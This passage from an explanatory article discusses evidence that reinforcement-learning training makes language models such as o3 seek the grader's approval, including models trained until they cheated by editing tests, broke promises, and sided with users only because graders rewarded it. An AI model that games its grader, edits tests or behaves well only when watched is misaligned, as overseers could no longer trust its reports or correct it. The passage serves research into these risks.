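| What the documents said | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
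| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise in the 87% case about as often as it had before it learned from the documents. The documents had their largest effect in the other case, where they made it honest. It was honest there largely because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, though someone who saw only that case might conclude that training had given it a commitment to honesty. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar result.

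Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For a choice between two ways of writing lists in Python, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in one model, up from 33 in its original version, and 15 points in the other, up from 2. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had probably learned something more general than how to edit them.

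All the evidence about how reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short tasks. A model could seem to favour one authority because its documents were more convincing, but that can't easily explain why later versions of o3 responded more strongly to the same documents. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to reproduce the effect in OLMo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. The training may affect the two models differently. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could mean the test needs more adjustment.

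Newer models show signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had internal representations of its grader, and that suppressing them changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

### Why more varied training may not help

The usual remedy for a byproduct is to add more varied examples. If a robot has learned to open doors only in daylight, its developers can add examples of doors being opened at night. But a grader scores every task, so adding tasks doesn't produce examples without a grader.

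Training on more varied tasks could even make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a company spreads 100,000 training attempts evenly over 10 tasks. A habit that works in only one task can earn reward at most 10,000 times. With 1,000 tasks, it can earn reward at most 100 times. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 100,000 attempts either way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because it reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more situations.

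*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate when training is diverse enough, even if it is very improbable at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by about the same factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Such measurements would help researchers test arguments like these, most of which are still qualitative.

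Seeking reward works across many tasks, but so do arithmetic and doing what the developers intended. The variety of tasks therefore explains why training might favour a general goal over a collection of narrow habits, but not why that goal would be the grader's approval. One possible reason is that the grader makes mistakes. If it is wrong in 2% of the 100,000 attempts, then in 2,000 of them a model that predicts the grader can score better than one that does the task as intended. Better graders would reduce this advantage. So would scoring answers as tied when they only look different in quality, if a careful judge can recognise such cases.

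With a perfect grader, the two goals would earn the same reward in training, so nobody could tell from the rewards which one the model had learned. Højmark and colleagues make this point about adding training cases in which a suspected byproduct conflicts with the true goal. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader wants in those cases will behave well, so training won't penalise it.

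Developers could try to train against reward-seeking by inventing conflicts between a grader and users, then rewarding the model for siding with the users. But a real grader would have to give that reward, and a reward-seeker would side with the users to get it. Højmark and colleagues found examples of this reasoning when they stated such conflicts openly in the prompt. In one transcript they selected, the model concluded that it should choose the users' preference because graders would reward that choice.
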